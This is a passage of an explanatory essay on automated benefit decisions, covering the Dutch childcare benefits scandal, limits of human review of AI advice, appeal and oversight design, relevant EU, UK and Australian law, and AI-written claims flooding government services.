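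An appeal can restore her payment and alert the office to the other 7,919 people, but only if whoever hears it interprets the law differently from the office. In the Netherlands, the highest court for benefit disputes shared the tax office's interpretation of the law for eight years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and checks later whether the parent was entitled to it. Under its "all-or-nothing" rule, parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost, including their own share, could lose the whole year's benefit.

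Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80% of it, and she can prove payment of only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. If the benefit is proportional to the proven costs of €9,900, she is entitled to €7,920 and should repay €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay €8,000, a hundred times as much.

Staff applied this rule, but from 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to select some of the parents they checked. The model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which has no bearing on whether someone paid a childcare bill. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because of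 a second nationality.

The model and the rule both needed fixing. A fairer model would have spread the checks differently, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same rule.

Fraud investigations also led to checks. In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of 235 parents at once, in a case known as CAF 11. The parents had to prove their entitlement, but the office did not tell them what information it needed, according to the tax publisher Nextens. It defended one family's loss of benefit by pointing to a €115 gap in the payments for 2013. It told another family that they had not paid all their costs for 2014. The court found that the family could not pay for September to December because the office had suddenly stopped their benefit, Nextens also reports.

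The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that stopping the whole group's benefits was premature and poorly founded, according to BTW Media. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer in the tax administration, was among the officials who warned early. She is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

### Eight years in which the court agreed

The court, the administrative law division of the Council of State (Raad van State), applied the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 to October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. The court's former chairman, van Ettekoven, attributes the first rulings to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He writes that the court then stayed in a "strict groove" for too long. Because it regarded the law as mandatory, it believed it could not consider whether the result was proportionate.

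In late 2012, the Ministry of Finance considered softening the rule for parents who had not paid their own share. The court ruled against a parent on 19 December, and the ministry decided to follow the ruling, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Officials returned to the idea in late 2014, but the plan made no progress until the court changed its position.

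A working group at the court later concluded, in Raad van State's *Verslag werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming*, that the court had regrettably followed the tax office's reading. The ministry then treated the court's agreement as a reason to keep that reading. Every appeal that a parent lost on this point made the rule look sounder, so the number of successful appeals would not have shown the office that anything was wrong with it.

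On 23 October 2019 the court changed course in two rulings. It accepted that parents could be entitled to benefit in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the tax office had to weigh the consequences before recovering the full amount. The court did this without Parliament rewriting the law. Some legal scholars argue that the law had never required the harsher reading, but van Ettekoven also blames the legislature for a strict law.

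The government apologised in March 2020. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a letter to parliament, names biased methods of fighting fraud, the all-or-nothing rules and political pressure among the causes. A parliamentary committee reported that December on what it called unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The court apologised later that year. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports that the court's chairman said it should have given the parents better legal protection.

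A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, found that the cabinet, parliament and the courts had all failed. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. That number does not show how many would have stayed at home without their parents' debts.

### Who was a victim?

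Almost 70,000 parents have applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the number of victims at 44,000 and the budget at nearly €12 billion, not all of which had been spent.

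About 14,740 recognised parents, a third of the total, had failed an initial, quicker check. The state recognised them only at a full assessment, when staff had more time and information and the parents could give their own account.

The state may also have recognised too many people as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. The state had counted parents as victims if the tax office stopped their benefit without first sending a letter. It believed parents who said they had not received one, because officials assumed that the records of these letters were incomplete. Government auditors concluded in 2026 that the records were reliable.

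At €30,000 or more each, 20,000 wrong awards would cost at least €600 million. The ministry says it cannot tell how many awards were wrong without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, the compensation scheme also had a mis-specified target, this time in the claimants' favour. The scheme used a claimant's statement that no letter came as a proxy for having had no chance to respond, and officials did not let staff check that statement against the records.

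In September 2026 the foundation that handles most claims for additional damage was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

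### How much can a reviewer check?

A public body could instead have a person approve each adverse action before it takes effect. If a system proposes 1,000 actions a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours a day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the office needs 28 reviewers. With seven, it can spend only two and a half minutes on each case.

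The invented office's agents propose 9,920 closures on the first day. Its 28 reviewers would need about ten working days to review them. If managers count the waiting cases as a backlog, the reviewers will be under pressure to go faster.

Reviewers with enough time may still accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. Across the experiments, people who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer from it overruled it only about a fifth of the time.

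Training does not reliably solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study is small, but the participants were qualified and working in their own field.

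The way an office organises the review also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A benefits office creates the same imbalance in effort if approving a closure takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

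People may not trust software more than they trust colleagues. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants soon after the benefits scandal, to compare how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily. So replacing the software with an expert who gave the same wrong advice might not have made the reviewers any more critical.

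In all these experiments, the reviewers could in principle have recognised the bad advice, but the invented office's reviewers could not have done so from the travel records alone. Even with better evidence, reviewers who overruled only a fifth of the 7,920 wrong closures would let 6,336 through.

The office could instead use the same 167 hours to review 83 randomly chosen cases for two hours each, long enough to telephone the claimant and read the statute. Reviewers would find the faulty definition on the first day, since about 66 of the 83 people would be at home. But the office would have to hold the other closures until it had the result, because nobody would have looked at them.

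### Getting the information to someone who can act

Several changes to the procedure would help the mother, and some would also tell the office more about its definition:

| Design | Effect for the mother | What the office learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before action | She can explain before she loses money | Objections arrive before the harm | She may miss the letter |
| Payment continues until a decision | She can pay the rent while she argues | Nothing by itself | Emigrants also keep being paid |
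| The office must prove its case | Silence does not count against her | Which cases it cannot prove | Some real overpayments go unrecovered |
| Random review of cases without an appeal | Someone may find her error even if she gives up | How often silence hides a mistake | Most people are outside the sample |
| Complaints grouped by cause | The office can correct her case along with the others | Which rule is producing the complaints | Staff have to record causes consistently |

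The first two work best together, because a letter gives little warning if payments stop the day it goes out. The notice should also give the definition the office used and the record it relied on, or she will not know that a missing ferry list is the problem.

The burden of proof can be shared. The office can reasonably ask a parent for a childcare receipt, since the parent is usually best placed to produce it. But when the office wants money back, it should have to show what the parent was not entitled to. In the Dutch example, it could have shown a €100 gap in the mother's payments, which would have supported a debt of €80.

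Appeals give a poor estimate of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose 800 people appeal against the office's 9,920 closures. Of these people, 792 are at home and eight have emigrated. The office might report that people accepted 92% of the closures. But 7,128 of the 9,120 people who did not appeal are also at home, so their closures were wrong too. The office would learn this only by tracing a sample of those who did not appeal.

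If different officers handle the 800 appeals, each may see a few claimants with unusual journeys and reopen their claims one by one, leaving the definition in force. Recording a cause for each case, such as "returned by ferry", would show that hundreds of people had the same complaint about the same version of the target. Someone with the power to pause that version should see the number of cases with each cause every week.

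Settling cases individually can also keep a court from deciding whether the rule is lawful, as it did for a while with Robodebt. Settlements can benefit claimants, who get their money sooner, but the office should still record the cause of each settled case.

These measures would not have been enough in the Netherlands if staff had counted only the appeals that parents won. An office also has to count the complaints in the appeals that people lose. It could flag every debt that is more than, for example, ten times the amount of the mistake behind it, and send a sample to a lawyer who has not worked on the rule. This check would have flagged the €8,000 demand over a missing €100 even while the court considered it lawful.

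### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. National law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a benefits office relies heavily on a score, even if staff confirm each decision.

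These rules cover simple arithmetic as well as AI. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require human oversight of AI systems that decide on essential benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

The UK used to restrict automated decisions but now allows most of them with safeguards, under changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Public bodies can generally make significant decisions without human involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

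These UK rules cover only decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved. HMRC could therefore argue that they would not cover its child benefit suspensions, because staff made each decision, however little evidence they had. The safeguards also do not require the office to keep paying until it has heard from the claimant.

Australia does not yet have a general law of this kind. In response to the Robodebt inquiry, its government began consulting in November 2024 on a framework for automated decisions across government, which is still being planned. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. This will tell the public that a system exists, but it will not give claimants a right to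 human review.

These laws mainly concern whether a person took part in a decision or can reconsider it. Human officials and then human judges considered the Dutch parents' cases, and the parents still lost. A right to human review protects people better if the reviewer must compare the instruction with the statute and can suspend the instruction for everyone.

### Claims and appeals written with AI

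Language models make it much easier to object. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could prepare and submit an appeal over a council tax band for about 12p. A claimant who is ill or cannot afford a lawyer might be able to respond only with a tool that explains the notice and drafts a reply before the deadline.

The same tools can overload the offices that read the replies. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (August 2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan looked for cases in which AI had increased the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a service. They started with 2,288 services in 12 countries and identified 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of these cases, and another reputable source did in the rest.

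The study does not prove that AI caused the increases or measure how much it contributed. Some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The study may also miss cases, because officials notice long machine-written letters more easily than short forms that an agent has filled in. In 87% of the cases, the apparent cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, which people then submitted themselves. The study found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

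Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win. Most people in the 84 cases seemed to be acting in good faith, with exceptions such as people who used fake medical certificates to claim disability benefit in Brazil.

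Governments responded in just over half of the cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools of their own, usually for one step of the work, and in 13 they made small changes to the service. In 14 they made it harder to submit a request, for example by blocking some internet addresses. Such barriers are quick to introduce and usually work, but they deter poorer and less confident people most. Charging for a benefits application is also illegal in many places. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find their most exposed services now and build digital identity checks into them, so they can limit repeated requests from one person without charging everyone.

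Appeals can warn an office that its target is wrong, so a barrier to appeals also blocks that warning. Suppose AI tools raise the number of appeals in the invented office from 800 to 4,000. At three hours each, they would take 12,000 hours instead of 2,400. If nearly all of them come from people who are at home, the office can resolve most of them by withdrawing its definition and reopening the claims. If the definition is sound and most of the appeals are weak, the extra appeals delay the few people with a good case.

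The office can tell which situation it is in by choosing 50 appeals at random and finding out where the people who filed them live. Similar wording is weak evidence of a common cause, because letters written with the same AI tool may look alike even when the claimants' circumstances have nothing in common.
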